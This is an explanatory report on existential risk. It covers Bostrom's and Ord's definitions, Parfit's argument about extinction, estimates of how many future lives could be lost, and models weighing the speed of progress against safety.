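# Existential risk as the permanent loss of humanity's potential

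## What is an existential risk?

An existential risk is a risk to the whole of humanity's future. Human extinction is the clearest case. The term also covers disasters that leave people alive but permanently ruin what they and their descendants could have achieved, such as a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or a worldwide tyranny that never ends. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in *Existential Risks* (2002). A small academic field has since grown up around it, along with an ethical argument that if the future could be very long and very good, losing it might be worse than anything in recorded history. This report uses "existential catastrophe" for the event itself and "existential risk" for the chance of one.

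### Origins

People have told stories about the end of the world for about as long as they have been writing, but in most of them somebody survives, on Earth or in an afterlife. The idea that humanity might go extinct from natural causes is recent. Beard and Torres (2024) explain why in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field. Most naturalists did not believe that any species could die out until Georges Cuvier studied the bones of mammoths and mastodons, and most did not think of humans as one species among others until Darwin. Religious accounts of the end remained dominant well into the nineteenth century. Apart from the slow running-down of the universe, scientists did not agree on any mechanism that could plausibly kill everybody until after the Second World War.

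Veterans of the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose Doomsday Clock first appeared in 1947, set at seven minutes to midnight. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, chiefly through radioactive fallout. By the early 1980s the worry had shifted from fallout to soot. The astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled a "nuclear winter", in which smoke from firestorms blocks sunlight and harvests fail across the world. Sagan also calculated that if humanity lasted another ten million years, some 500 trillion people might yet live. His calculation counted the people who would never be born if humanity died out, whereas most earlier nuclear warnings had focused on the people a war would kill.

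### Parfit's comparison

The British philosopher Derek Parfit based an argument on the same idea in the closing pages of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. Parfit believed most people would see a greater difference between the first two outcomes than between the last two, a claim researchers have since tested in surveys. He thought the difference between the last two was very much greater.

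Parfit argued that going from 99% of people dead to everyone dead would be a greater loss than going from peace to 99% dead, because extinction would also prevent the rest of civilised history. With a world population of eight billion, the first 99% is 7.92 billion deaths and the last 1% is only 80 million. But the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so if the surviving 1% rebuild, nearly all of civilised history still lies ahead. Parfit wrote that if the whole of this possible history lasted a day, what has happened so far would be only a fraction of a second. Five thousand years out of a billion is equivalent to about 0.4 seconds of that day.

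Parfit described two kinds of reason why the loss of humanity's future would matter. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the happiness in them, would agree with the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick that destroying mankind would be the greatest conceivable crime. Parfit wrote that, on their view, its badness would lie in the "vast reduction of the possible sum of happiness". The other kind of reason concerns the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. Humanity's highest achievements in these areas would come in future centuries, and people who care little about the sum of happiness can still care about losing them.

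### Four terms from ethics

The utilitarian answer rests on the **total view**, on which an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains, no matter who has it or when. A happy person born in the year 5000 counts as much as a happy person alive today, and if the future person is never born, the world is worse by the wellbeing their life would have contained.

Many philosophers reject this. On a **person-affecting view**, what matters is how well things go for people who exist or will exist anyway, and there is no general reason to bring more happy people into being. Jan Narveson summed up the view in a slogan, quoted by Beard and Torres, that describes utilitarians as "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Bostrom (2003) points out in *Astronomical Waste* that on such a view, human extinction is bad only because it makes past or ongoing lives worse.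 The last step between Parfit's three outcomes then adds 80 million deaths and whatever the loss of a future takes away from people who have already lived, but nothing for the unborn. The ordinary answer, that the first step is the greater one, then looks right. Parfit's ranking therefore depends on some view about the value of lives, or achievements, that do not yet exist, as well as on the facts about nuclear war.

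A risk is only a chance of something bad, so arguments about existential risk need a way to account for probability. They usually use **expected value**, the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a rescue team can either save 100 people for certain or try a plan with a 1% chance of saving 20,000 and a 99% chance of saving nobody. The expected value of the first option is 100 lives, and that of the second is 0.01 × 20,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 200 lives. By this measure the team should take the gamble, even though it will fail 99 times in 100. Much of the reasoning about existential risk similarly favors a small chance of a large benefit over a certain but smaller one, with far smaller probabilities and far larger benefits. A reader who is uneasy about the rescue team's gamble therefore has some reason to be more uneasy about this reasoning.

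**Longtermism** is the view that effects on the very long-term future are a key concern, or the chief one, in today's most important decisions. It covers more than extinction, because there may be other ways to make the far future better or worse. People can also want to prevent extinction without accepting longtermism, since eight billion early deaths would be reason enough.

### Two definitions, and a shorter one

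The worst outcome Parfit considered was extinction. In 2002, Bostrom noted that other disasters could destroy the same future, and grouped them by what they would destroy instead of by their causes. He originally defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and his 2003 paper on astronomical waste keeps that wording. Beard and Torres say existential risk studies began as a unified field with the 2002 article, and call its definition perhaps the most canonical to date.

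Bostrom revised this definition eleven years later in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). In the revised version, an existential risk threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and drastic ...". The new word "premature" accounts for the fact that everything ends eventually, if only because the universe runs down. Bostrom counts extinction as premature if it comes before technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has close to the greatest feasible control over nature. A civilisation that realised a reasonably large part of its potential and then died out when the stars did would be an existential success. "Desirable", also new, makes explicit that the potential must be for something worth having, since a civilisation might grow enormously and still contain nothing of value.

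A less visible change also affects extinctions that might not be bad. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that if it were better not to exist, humanity's collective suicide should not count as an existential disaster. His 2013 definition counts every premature extinction, even one that some theories of value would judge fairly benign, and he says explicitly that badness is not part of the definition. This seems better because it leaves open whether an existential catastrophe would be bad, a question on which philosophers disagree.

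Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which brought the subject to a general readership, gives the shortest definition: existential risks are "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord wrote a doctorate under Parfit, and *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers*, in Times Higher Education, traces the book's origins to that period and to the ending of *Reasons and Persons*. According to *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023), a survey of possible definitions, the shortening changed very little. Ord doesn't mention extinction separately because an extinct humanity already has no potential left. He also drops the word "permanent", but his discussion makes clear that the loss must still be permanent. Losing our potential, he writes elsewhere in the book, "means getting locked into a bad set of futures", which might be futures without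 humans, without civilisation, or with a civilisation in some terrible form. The whole definition now depends on the word "potential", which is hard to define.

Risk in this literature is relative to the evidence people have, so a danger can count as a risk even if it later proves to have been physically impossible. Before the first atomic test, some of the people building the bomb worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have, but nobody could be sure of that at the time, so Bostrom counts the test as the first man-made existential risk.

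### Who "humanity" is, and why extinction is not the test

Bostrom's definitions refer to Earth-originating intelligent life, and "humanity" in this literature is shorthand for that phrase. "Intelligent" here means roughly capable of developing language, science, technology and a culture that accumulates. Bostrom avoids *Homo sapiens* because, he argues, the boundary of a biological species need not match anything we have reason to value. If our descendants changed so much, through evolution or their own technology, that they could no longer interbreed with us, a biologist would record the end of a species. But if those descendants led good lives, it is hard to see what would be catastrophic about the change. Bostrom also suggests that permanently preventing such a transformation might itself be an existential catastrophe, which is a much more contentious claim.

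Greaves makes the phrase more precise. The life should be sentient as well as intelligent. It need not stay on Earth. If people were thriving on other planets, an empty Earth would not be an existential catastrophe. Unrelated aliens cannot make up for our loss, because the definition concerns the value that would disappear with us, not its share of all the value in the cosmos.

It follows that the extinction of *Homo sapiens* is not sufficient for an existential catastrophe. The species might give way to worthy successors, or it might die out at the very end of a long and full history. (The premature extinction of the whole line, successors included, does suffice, since Bostrom's definition names it.) Nor is extinction necessary. Greaves gives three cases in which humanity survives:

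- A nuclear war or a pandemic cuts the population to a remnant living at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never returns.
- A totalitarian regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, and most people from then on live very poor lives.
- Extreme climate change permanently lowers the number of people the Earth can support, without bringing the date of extinction any nearer.

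Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes into four classes, the first of which is extinction. In the other three, most of what the future could have held is lost, much as it would be if everyone had died.

### Scope and severity

Many terrible things fall outside the definition, and Bostrom drew a grid to show which risks meet it. The 2002 version has six boxes, arranged by scope, which is the size of the group at risk, and by how badly the disaster affects the group's members. People can recover from an endurable disaster or find ways of coping with it, while a terminal one kills them or irreversibly cripples their prospects.

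| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

In this grid, "global" does not distinguish everyone alive now from everyone who will ever live. Bostrom separated the two in 2013. His revised scale of scope runs from personal, local and global to trans-generational (affecting humanity for numerous generations) and pan-generational (affecting all or almost all future generations). Severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing (causing death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life). Existential risks are at least pan-generational in scope and at least crushing in severity. Probability is a third dimension.

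A worldwide tyranny that soon falls is therefore not an existential catastrophe, because its scope is too small. Bostrom had already classed a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as endurable global disasters, though he insisted that both would be extremely horrible. Ord likewise doesn't count new dark ages as existential catastrophes. Writers often call disasters on this scale global catastrophes, but the review *Extinction of the human species* points out that the term "global catastrophic risk" has no single precise definition.

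The two categories differ in whether humanity recovers, and the death toll alone doesn't determine that. Bostrom observes that the Spanish flu, the Holocaust and both world wars scarcely show on a graph of world population over the past century. An existential catastrophe might well appear there as a sharp drop, but the drop would not be what made it existential. In Parfit's second outcome, a war leaves 80 million survivors. If they rebuild, the war was the worst disaster in history but not an existential one. If they never can, it belongs in the same category as the war that killed everyone, and the great difference Parfit saw between the two mostly disappears.

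## What is astronomical waste, and how large is it?

Parfit's argument holds even if humanity never leaves Earth, but Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. The rest, like the light of almost every other star, passes into empty space. In 2003 Bostrom argued that an advanced civilisation could use this energy to support enormous numbers of people living good lives. He called the loss of those lives while the energy goes unused "astronomical waste". The loss grows with every year that space settlement is delayed, even if settlement eventually succeeds.

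Later writers often use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss of a future that never happens. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term gives several examples, including Siebe Rozendal's 2019 statement that extinction would be an "astronomical waste". "Astronomical stakes", the title of a talk Bostrom gave in 2015, is a clearer name for this larger loss. Bostrom's 2003 figures for delay are rates, in lives per second or per century of delay, while his 2013 figures are totals for the whole future.

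### The 2003 estimate

Bostrom limits the calculation to the Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and holds, on his rough figure, 10^13 (ten trillion) stars. In the main version, people are simulated minds, which run on computers instead of brains. He takes the computing power available from one star, 10^42 operations per second, from an unpublished manuscript by Robert Bradbury on vast computers powered by stars. A human brain, on a typical estimate, performs 10^17 operations per second or fewer, and Bostrom thinks a convincing simulated environment would need little more. The steps are:

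- 10^13 stars × 10^42 operations per second = 10^55 operations per second.
- 10^55 ÷ 10^17 operations per second for each mind = 10^38 minds running at once.
- If each life lasts a century, that makes 10^38 lives per century.
- A century has about 3.16 × 10^9 seconds, and 10^38 ÷ (3.16 × 10^9) is about 3.2 × 10^28 lives per second.

Bostrom rounds the last figure up to "about 10^29", which is roughly three times too high. Later in the paper he writes "more than 10^29", but his inputs support that only if the average life lasts less than about 32 years.

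For readers who doubt that a computer could house a person, he repeats the calculation with biological humans. He supposes that an average star could sustain 10^10 of them, which gives 10^23 people at once and about 3.2 × 10^13 lives per second. This time he rounds down, to "over 10^13". The two versions differ by a factor of 10^15, although dividing the rounded figures gives 10^16.

The rounding doesn't affect his argument, which requires only that the numbers be huge. The inputs are a bigger source of error. Nobody has built anything like Bradbury's computers, and the figure of ten billion people per star is an assumption with no derivation.

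### An estimate from entropy

Bostrom offered these figures in place of a larger one from Ćirković (2002), who put the loss at more than 10^46 lives per century in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance*. Stars turn concentrated energy into diffuse light, which is then of little use. Ćirković estimates how much information a civilisation could have processed with that energy at the temperature of space, 2.73 degrees above absolute zero. *Forecast for the Next Eon*, an expanded version of the paper, gives a figure of 5 × 10^70 bits per century for a supercluster as bright as 10^12 Suns. He assumes that the civilisation captures a tenth of this and divides by 10^23 bits for each human being, which gives 5 × 10^46 lives.

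Bostrom set the estimate aside because it assumes that all the lost entropy could have done useful work, which no known technology comes close to achieving. That is a poor assumption for a figure meant as a lower bound. (Ćirković in fact assumes a tenth, but a tenth of the physical limit is still far out of reach.)

The divisor, 10^23 bits, also needs correcting. The physicist Freeman Dyson derived it in 1979 from the heat a person gives off in about one second, a single moment of awareness, so dividing by it gives the number of moments rather than lifetimes. A century contains about three billion seconds, which brings the corrected figure to around 10^37 lives per century, compared with Bostrom's 10^38. The two methods share few inputs and now agree to within a factor of ten, though both assume that a civilisation could harness the light of an entire supercluster.

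### Totals for the whole future

A total depends on how far settlement spreads and how long it lasts. In 2013 Bostrom gave three:

- **Earth alone:** one billion people for one billion years, or 10^16 lives of a century each.
- **Biological humans across the accessible universe:** 10^34 years of life, or 10^32 lives. One star in a thousand has a planet that supports a billion people for a billion years.
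- **Simulated minds across the same region:** 10^54 years of life, or 10^52 lives. This uses Bradbury's figure again and assumes that stars last five billion years on average.

The biological assumptions are far more cautious than those in the 2003 paper. A billion people for every thousand stars is an average of one million per star, down from ten billion. At that lower density, each second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean losing about three billion biological lives instead of 32 trillion.

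The 2013 paper also mistakenly equates 10^54 years of simulated life with 10^71 operations, which is the result of multiplying 10^54 by 10^17 operations per second without converting years into seconds. The correct product is about 3 × 10^78. The error does not affect the number of life-years.

Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, reports that Bostrom raised the totals again in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), to at least 10^35 biological lives or 10^58 simulated ones. The biological total rose a thousandfold in a year and the simulated total a millionfold, which suggests that the totals depend heavily on the choice of inputs. Newberry adds that these are estimates of how many people could exist, which is a separate question from how many to expect.

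### What can still be reached

The Virgo Supercluster is a tiny part of what humanity might settle. In the standard cosmological model, the expansion of space is speeding up, so nothing that leaves Earth today can ever get beyond a certain distance, even at the speed of light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts this limit at 16.5 billion light years. The region inside it holds less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can observe, but that is still about 20 billion galaxies. They contain between 10^21 and 10^23 stars, at least a hundred million times as many as Bostrom counted in 2003.

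Only a civilisation travelling at close to the speed of light could reach all of them. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so ships travelling at a tenth of that speed would reach only a thousandth as much matter.

The reachable region shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, or about three galaxies. By Ord's calculations, a delay of a million years would put about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of range, and a delay of a billion years about 20%. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would remain within reach. If stars last five billion years on average, each year of delay also wastes one five-billionth of their light. Astronomical waste therefore amounts to a huge number of lives but a tiny share of what is available. In *The Precipice*, Ord argues that how much we hurry should depend on the share.

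The share might be smaller still. Stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7%. Ord points out that if a civilisation could tap that source, the starlight lost before the civilisation arrived would be a trivial part of its energy supply. A civilisation might also save its energy until the universe was older and colder, when each operation would take less energy. Bostrom cites an upper limit of 10^121 operations for a civilisation that waited as long as possible. Ord doubts that any hardware could work reliably at such low temperatures, and notes that Charles Bennett and colleagues have questioned the benefit of waiting.

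All these limits depend on the standard model of cosmology. If the dark energy that drives the expansion behaves differently, the expansion might tear galaxies apart and end everything early, or it might slow enough to remove the limit on travel. When Ord wrote, the best measurements fitted this model but could not exclude either alternative.

### Later population estimates

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) uses Newberry's estimates for six possible futures. Its "digital" futures include any conscious artificial mind whose moral status is at least comparable to a human's.

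| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth, digital | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, digital | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, digital | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

In the first row, humanity lasts a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species, with a population of around eleven billion. The result is a hundred times lower than Bostrom's 10^16 because he assumed humanity would last as long as the Earth stays habitable. For the Solar System, Newberry assumes people use the Sun's entire output and live mostly in artificial habitats, which gives 2 × 10^19 people around a single star. Bostrom's 2013 figure was an average of a million per star, and this difference explains much of why one galaxy in this table holds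 more biological people than his whole accessible universe.

The largest scenario tends to dominate the expected number of lives. Greaves and MacAskill show that even a 0.01% chance of the biological Milky Way scenario contributes 10^32 expected lives. Newberry's overall estimate is about 10^30, or around 10^28 on extremely pessimistic assumptions about settlement. These averages are hard to reconcile with the table, because even an average of 10^30 requires the chance of the biological Milky Way scenario to be at most one in a million, and that of the digital one at most one in 10^15. A reader who thinks either scenario is more likely than that should expect more lives.

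### Which figures depend on which assumptions

The largest estimates depend on space settlement. Without it, only Bostrom's 10^16 and the two Earth rows of the table remain, and there is no astronomical waste in the original sense, because there is no settlement to delay. The expected number of future lives is still large. A 0.1% chance of lasting a billion years, with ten billion lives per century, already gives 10^14 expected lives, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper.

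Greaves and MacAskill know of no scientific obstacle to space settlement, but this falls short of evidence that it would work. A ship travelling between groups of galaxies would have to last for millions of years, then slow down and found a new outpost. Ord thinks this would be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans.

That difficulty connects settlement to a second assumption, that digital minds are possible and conscious. If they are not, the 10^38 minds in the supercluster fall to 10^23 people, and the 10^54 life-years fall to 10^34. Anyone sceptical about digital minds should also be more doubtful about these biological totals, because digital minds are the travellers best suited to the journey.

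The remaining assumptions concern the value of these lives rather than their number. Bostrom assumes the lives would be worth living, and calls this a weak assumption because people commonly think it true of lives today. People disagree about whether the future would be good, and if future lives were bad, delay would be a benefit.

He also assumes that value adds up, so one person's welfare counts just as much however many other people are happy. His conclusion can hold even if this is only partly true. If diversity is part of what makes a future good, extra people may add less and less diversity, but the conclusion stands as long as some other significant part of value keeps growing with population. If all value levelled off, however, a future with 10^52 lives might be hardly better than one with 10^32.

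Finally, Bostrom gives future lives the same weight as present ones. He says that some discounting would leave his conclusion intact, but a constant annual rate would not. At 1% a year, 10^38 people living ten thousand years from now would together count for less than one person today, and settling the supercluster would take tens of millions of years even at the speed of light. His conclusion would hold only if the discount rate fell toward zero over time, or if each future life kept some minimum weight.

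### If another civilisation gets there first

The estimates also leave out competition from other civilisations. Ćirković assumes that humanity is the first technological civilisation in its supercluster. Bostrom concedes that the larger the region considered, the less certain it is that nobody else will have settled much of it before humans arrive. Ord calculates that a civilisation setting out today from as far as 33 billion light years away could compete for some of the same galaxies. That is twice the distance humanity can reach, so competitors could come from a region with eight times the volume of the one humanity can reach. The apparent emptiness of the sky is limited reassurance, because a civilisation expanding at nearly the speed of light would arrive almost as soon as astronomers could see it.

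Alien competitors would reduce the totals for humanity, but their effect on astronomical waste depends on what they did with the galaxies they took. If they filled them with lives as good as ours would have been, the loss from humanity arriving late, or never, would be close to zero on the total view, because it doesn't matter on that view whose lives they are. If they left the galaxies barren, the full loss would remain. Delay could then waste much more than one part in five billion a year, since competitors might take galaxies that the expansion of space would have left within reach. On Greaves's reading of the definition, which leaves aliens out, human extinction would be an existential catastrophe in either case, but it could leave the universe as a whole almost as good as it would otherwise have been.

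## Why put safety before speed?

In his 2003 paper on astronomical waste, Bostrom argues that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technological progress. If every second of delay in settling space loses more lives than anyone has ever saved, utilitarians would seem to have reason to put everything into speed. But nobody can realistically change the date of settlement by more than years or decades, whereas galaxies last for billions of years. Such a delay would therefore lose only a tiny fraction of the future, while an existential catastrophe would lose nearly all of it. Bostrom concludes that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

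### Where the 10 million years comes from

Bostrom doesn't show his working, but a simple calculation gives his figure. Suppose a settled civilisation would produce the same amount of value every year until a fixed end date T years from now. A delay of d years loses d years of that value. Lowering the risk by p gains, on average, p × T years of it. The loss equals the gain when d = p × T. With p = 0.01 and T = one billion years, d is 10 million years.

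This slightly understates the case for safety, because a delay makes no difference if humanity doesn't survive to settle anything. If the chance of survival rises from q to q + p, the break-even delay is pT/(q + p). An extra percentage point therefore justifies a longer delay when humanity's chances are worse. Going from 80% to 81% is worth a delay of about 12 million years, while going from 10% to 11% is worth about 91 million.

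The answer also depends on how long the future is and on what slips away in the meantime. With Ord's figure of one part in five billion of the reachable universe lost each year, a delay costs a share of roughly d/T + d/(5 billion). That gives these break-even delays for one percentage point of risk:

| Length of the future | Counting lost time only | Counting lost galaxies too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 10,000 years | 10,000 years |
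| 1 billion years | 10 million years | 8.3 million years |
| 5 billion years | 50 million years | 25 million years |
| 1 trillion years | 10 billion years | 50 million years |

Because galaxies move out of reach while we wait, the longest delay worth accepting is about 50 million years, however long the future is. At the other end of the table, even a species with only a million years left should accept a delay about twice as long as writing has existed.

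Bostrom goes further and says that "even the slightest effect" on the probability of eventual settlement outweighs any effect on its timing. Taken literally, this is too strong. If the future lasts a billion years, cutting the risk by one part in a trillion is worth about nine hours, so it would not justify a day's delay. The calculation shows how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth, but not how much a given effort would change the risk or the timing. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now has a separate reason to hurry.

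### Four ways to change the future

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord puts speed and safety in a more general framework that includes other options. He plots the value humanity is producing at each moment against time, starting today. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve, V = ∫v(t)dt from 0 to T, which equals the average height times the duration.

The meaning of the height depends on one's theory of value. For a classical utilitarian it is all the happiness at a given moment minus all the suffering, but it could include knowledge, art or ecosystems. Ord needs only that value adds up and that each part of it belongs to a particular time. The total view meets both conditions, but ranking futures by the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live does not, because the value of one century then depends on what happens in the others. Ord gives later value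 the same weight as earlier value, and considers only futures of finite length.

He then defines four idealised changes to the curve, all of them small compared with the whole:

- An **advancement** shifts the curve d years earlier, as if civilisation's clock had jumped forward.
- A **speed-up** makes everything from now on happen s times as fast.
- A **gain** raises the curve by a fixed amount g at every moment.
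- An **enhancement** multiplies its height by k at every moment.

The value of an advancement or speed-up depends heavily on whether it also brings the end of the curve forward. If humanity will last until some outside event, such as the death of the Sun, an advancement of d years skips d years at today's height and adds d years at the final height. If the end also comes d years earlier, humanity loses the years at today's height and gains nothing. A speed-up with a fixed end similarly leaves extra time at roughly the final height, but one that also hastens the end gives people less time at every stage.

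Ord models existential risk as a single danger that humanity faces now. If humanity survives it, the whole future remains intact, and if not, approximately nothing remains. Lowering the risk multiplies the expected value of the future by r, the new chance of survival divided by the old one. In the table, N is the height of the curve now, E its height at the end and M its average height.

| Change | New curve | Value added if the end stays put | Value added if the end moves too |
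|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement | v(t + d) | (E − N) × d | −N × d |
| Speed-up | v(s × t) | (E − M) × (1 − 1/s) × T | −M × (1 − 1/s) × T |
| Gain | v(t) + g | g × T | – |
| Enhancement | k × v(t) | (k − 1) × M × T | – |
| Lower existential risk | v(t), more likely to happen | (r − 1) × M × T | – |

The advancement and speed-up formulas are approximations for small changes. To see what they imply, take a future of a million years in which humanity produces 1 unit of value a year today, 8 on average and 10 at the end:

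- Advancing everything by a year adds 9 units if the end stays put and loses 1 if it moves.
- A 1% speed-up adds about 20,000 units, or loses about 79,000.
- A permanent gain of 0.01 units a year adds 10,000.
- A 1% enhancement adds 80,000.
- Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% adds 100,000. (Counting the 20% chance of failure would shrink all these figures by the same fifth, so Ord leaves it out.)

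If the future lasts twice as long, every figure doubles except those for the advancement. If it is instead ten times as good, with an average of 80 units and a final level of 100, the enhancement and the safety improvement grow tenfold, but the gain stays at 10,000. So speed-ups, enhancements and lower existential risk scale with both the duration and the height of the future, while gains scale only with duration and advancements only with height.

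Bostrom compares an advancement with a reduction in existential risk, and Ord's formulas give the same result. When the average height is close to E − N, an advancement is worth more only if d/T is greater than r − 1. If the future lasts a million years, a one-year advancement is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. Ord thinks the latter is much more achievable, since moving civilisation ahead by a year might take something like a year's work from everyone alive.

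The value of an advancement can depend on the shape of the curve. If value grows with the volume of space that humanity occupies, and so with the cube of time, the curve's final height is four times its average. A year's advancement is then worth about four in a million instead of one. If value instead grew exponentially at 1% a year right up to the end, arriving a year early would make every later moment 1% better. The advancement would then act like an enhancement, and speed could compete with safety. Ord doubts that value could keep growing exponentially for so long, even though economic output has done so for the past few centuries.

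The same formula applies to enhancements and to reducing existential risk, so it gives no reason to prefer either. Ord favours safety because he thinks most improvements would have happened anyway. If somebody else would have made a discovery ten years later, making it now brings only ten years of benefit. Farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever invented it first probably gave humanity a head start rather than a lasting speed-up. Saving a species, however, can be a true gain because nobody can bring it back later. Improving humanity's values shortly before they become permanently fixed could also be a true enhancement. Existential catastrophes clearly have lasting effects, since they are irreversible by definition.

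### Progress that also brings the end closer

In his 2024 essay *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord argues that if advancing progress also brings humanity's end forward, this undermines a standard case for progress. Life has tended to get better, so if all kinds of progress moved a year ahead, people at almost every future date would be better off. But if the end also comes a year sooner, humanity gets the same history minus one year at today's level. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, so that the listener gets to the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

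Both kinds of ending are plausible. The Sun burning out, an asteroid impact or a supervolcanic eruption would come at the same time however fast technology advanced. Nuclear war, exhausted resources or a slow build-up of bureaucracy could come sooner if progress did. Ord suggests that economists have tended to miss the problem because they often model progress as continuing for ever. If progress never ends, bringing it forward always leaves more to come. He finds this uncomfortably like a Ponzi scheme, with each year's benefit borrowed from the next and the debt never falling due.

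A small chance of a fixed end may be enough to make advancement worthwhile. The formulas in the table give a positive average whenever that chance is greater than N/E. If the final years will be ten times as good as the present, any chance above 10% is enough. Ord calls this a promising way to save the argument. The benefit is modest, however. In the million-year example, a 50% chance of a fixed end makes a one-year advancement worth 4 units on average, out of a future worth 8 million.

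Bostrom's trade of speed for safety sacrifices even less if a delay also pushes back the end of humanity's future by the same amount. Humanity then loses no years by waiting, and the main loss is the galaxies that drift out of reach.

Ord recommends working out how progress and extinction are connected, or else promoting some kinds of progress ahead of others, which he calls differential progress. That might mean improving morals and institutions faster than technology. He does not conclude that progress is bad, but differential progress has an awkward implication for enthusiasts of progress in general. If advancing everything would do harm and advancing some parts would do good, then advancing only the remaining parts must do more harm than advancing everything.

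### When faster growth might be safer

Ord also leaves open the possibility that advancing progress by a year skips a year of danger. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use this idea to argue for speed on safety grounds. In their model, the hazard rate, or the chance of catastrophe per year, depends on the level of technology. Adding up the hazard over all future years gives the cumulative risk, X, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−X).

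Faster progress means fewer years at each level of technology. Suppose humanity must pass through a dangerous stage that takes 100 years, with a hazard of 0.2% a year. X, the total hazard over the stage, is then 0.2, and the chance of getting through is 82%. At twice the speed and the same yearly hazard, the stage lasts 50 years, X falls to 0.1, and the chance rises to 90%. People living at the time might still think speed was making the world more dangerous, because the worst years would arrive sooner.

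This works only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero, and fast enough for X to be finite. If it doesn't, a catastrophe is certain sooner or later, and a temporary burst of progress doesn't change that. Stopping progress also makes a catastrophe certain, because it freezes the hazard at its current level. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, a stagnant civilisation would last 1,000 years on average.

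Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the hazard to fall because safety is a luxury. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they will give up more consumption to reduce risk. The hazard rises while a society is too poor to pay for much safety and falls once it is rich enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a pattern in economics in which a problem first grows and then shrinks with wealth.

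In their model, survival is possible only if each doubling of consumption adds less to wellbeing than the one before, a condition they think the evidence supports. Safety measures must also be effective enough that a society can put all the proceeds of new technology into them and become safer without consuming less.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustrative simulation uses standard economic assumptions and starts with a 0.1% annual risk of existential catastrophe. It gives humanity a 65% chance of long-term survival, with the annual risk peaking about 25 years from now. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. If the future could last a billion years, Bostrom's method values that gain at about 7 million years, while arriving ten years early is worth at most ten. Almost all the benefit of speed in this model therefore comes from the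 higher chance of survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner share Bostrom's aim of making humanity safer, but they challenge the assumption that slowing down is the way to achieve it.

The result depends on safety keeping pace with technology. In a counterexample from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, safety improves over time regardless of how fast technology advances, and the hazard is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)². If technology grows slightly slower than linearly, X is finite and humanity may survive, but if it grows slightly faster, X is infinite and a catastrophe is certain. Safety could be this unresponsive to technology if treaties took decades to negotiate no matter how quickly laboratories worked.

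Governments may also choose badly. The philosopher David Thorstad raised this objection to an earlier version of the model in a paper summarised by the Global Priorities Institute, and doubted that spending more on safety would be enough to control the risks. The paper presenting the current model accepts that bad policy could reduce or reverse its result, but says the failure would have to be severe and lasting.

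The argument is also weaker if the danger comes from inventing technologies rather than from living with them. If ten experiments each have a 1% chance of destroying the world, humanity's chance of surviving all ten is about 90%, whether they take a year or a century. The safest course is not to run them at all. If experiments are more dangerous when many happen at once, running them faster increases the risk.

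Good policy can offset some of that harm in the 2024 model, but only under the assumption that one safety measure covers many experiments. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases fits that assumption, but protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say in the abstract of a later version that the growth rate with the least risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". They add, in a passage quoted in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that this rate may be finite when faster experimentation is disproportionately risky, but stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger.

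A commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, raises a different worry. If risk is low today but further growth would lead to a very high peak in risk, stagnation might be better than growth. Permanent stagnation would be better only under extreme assumptions. Even a 1% chance of getting past the peak to a billion-year future is worth 10 million years on average. To match that, a stagnant civilisation would need an annual risk below one in 10 million, and its years would have to be as good as those it gave up. A temporary pause is easier to defend if people use it to make the peak less dangerous.

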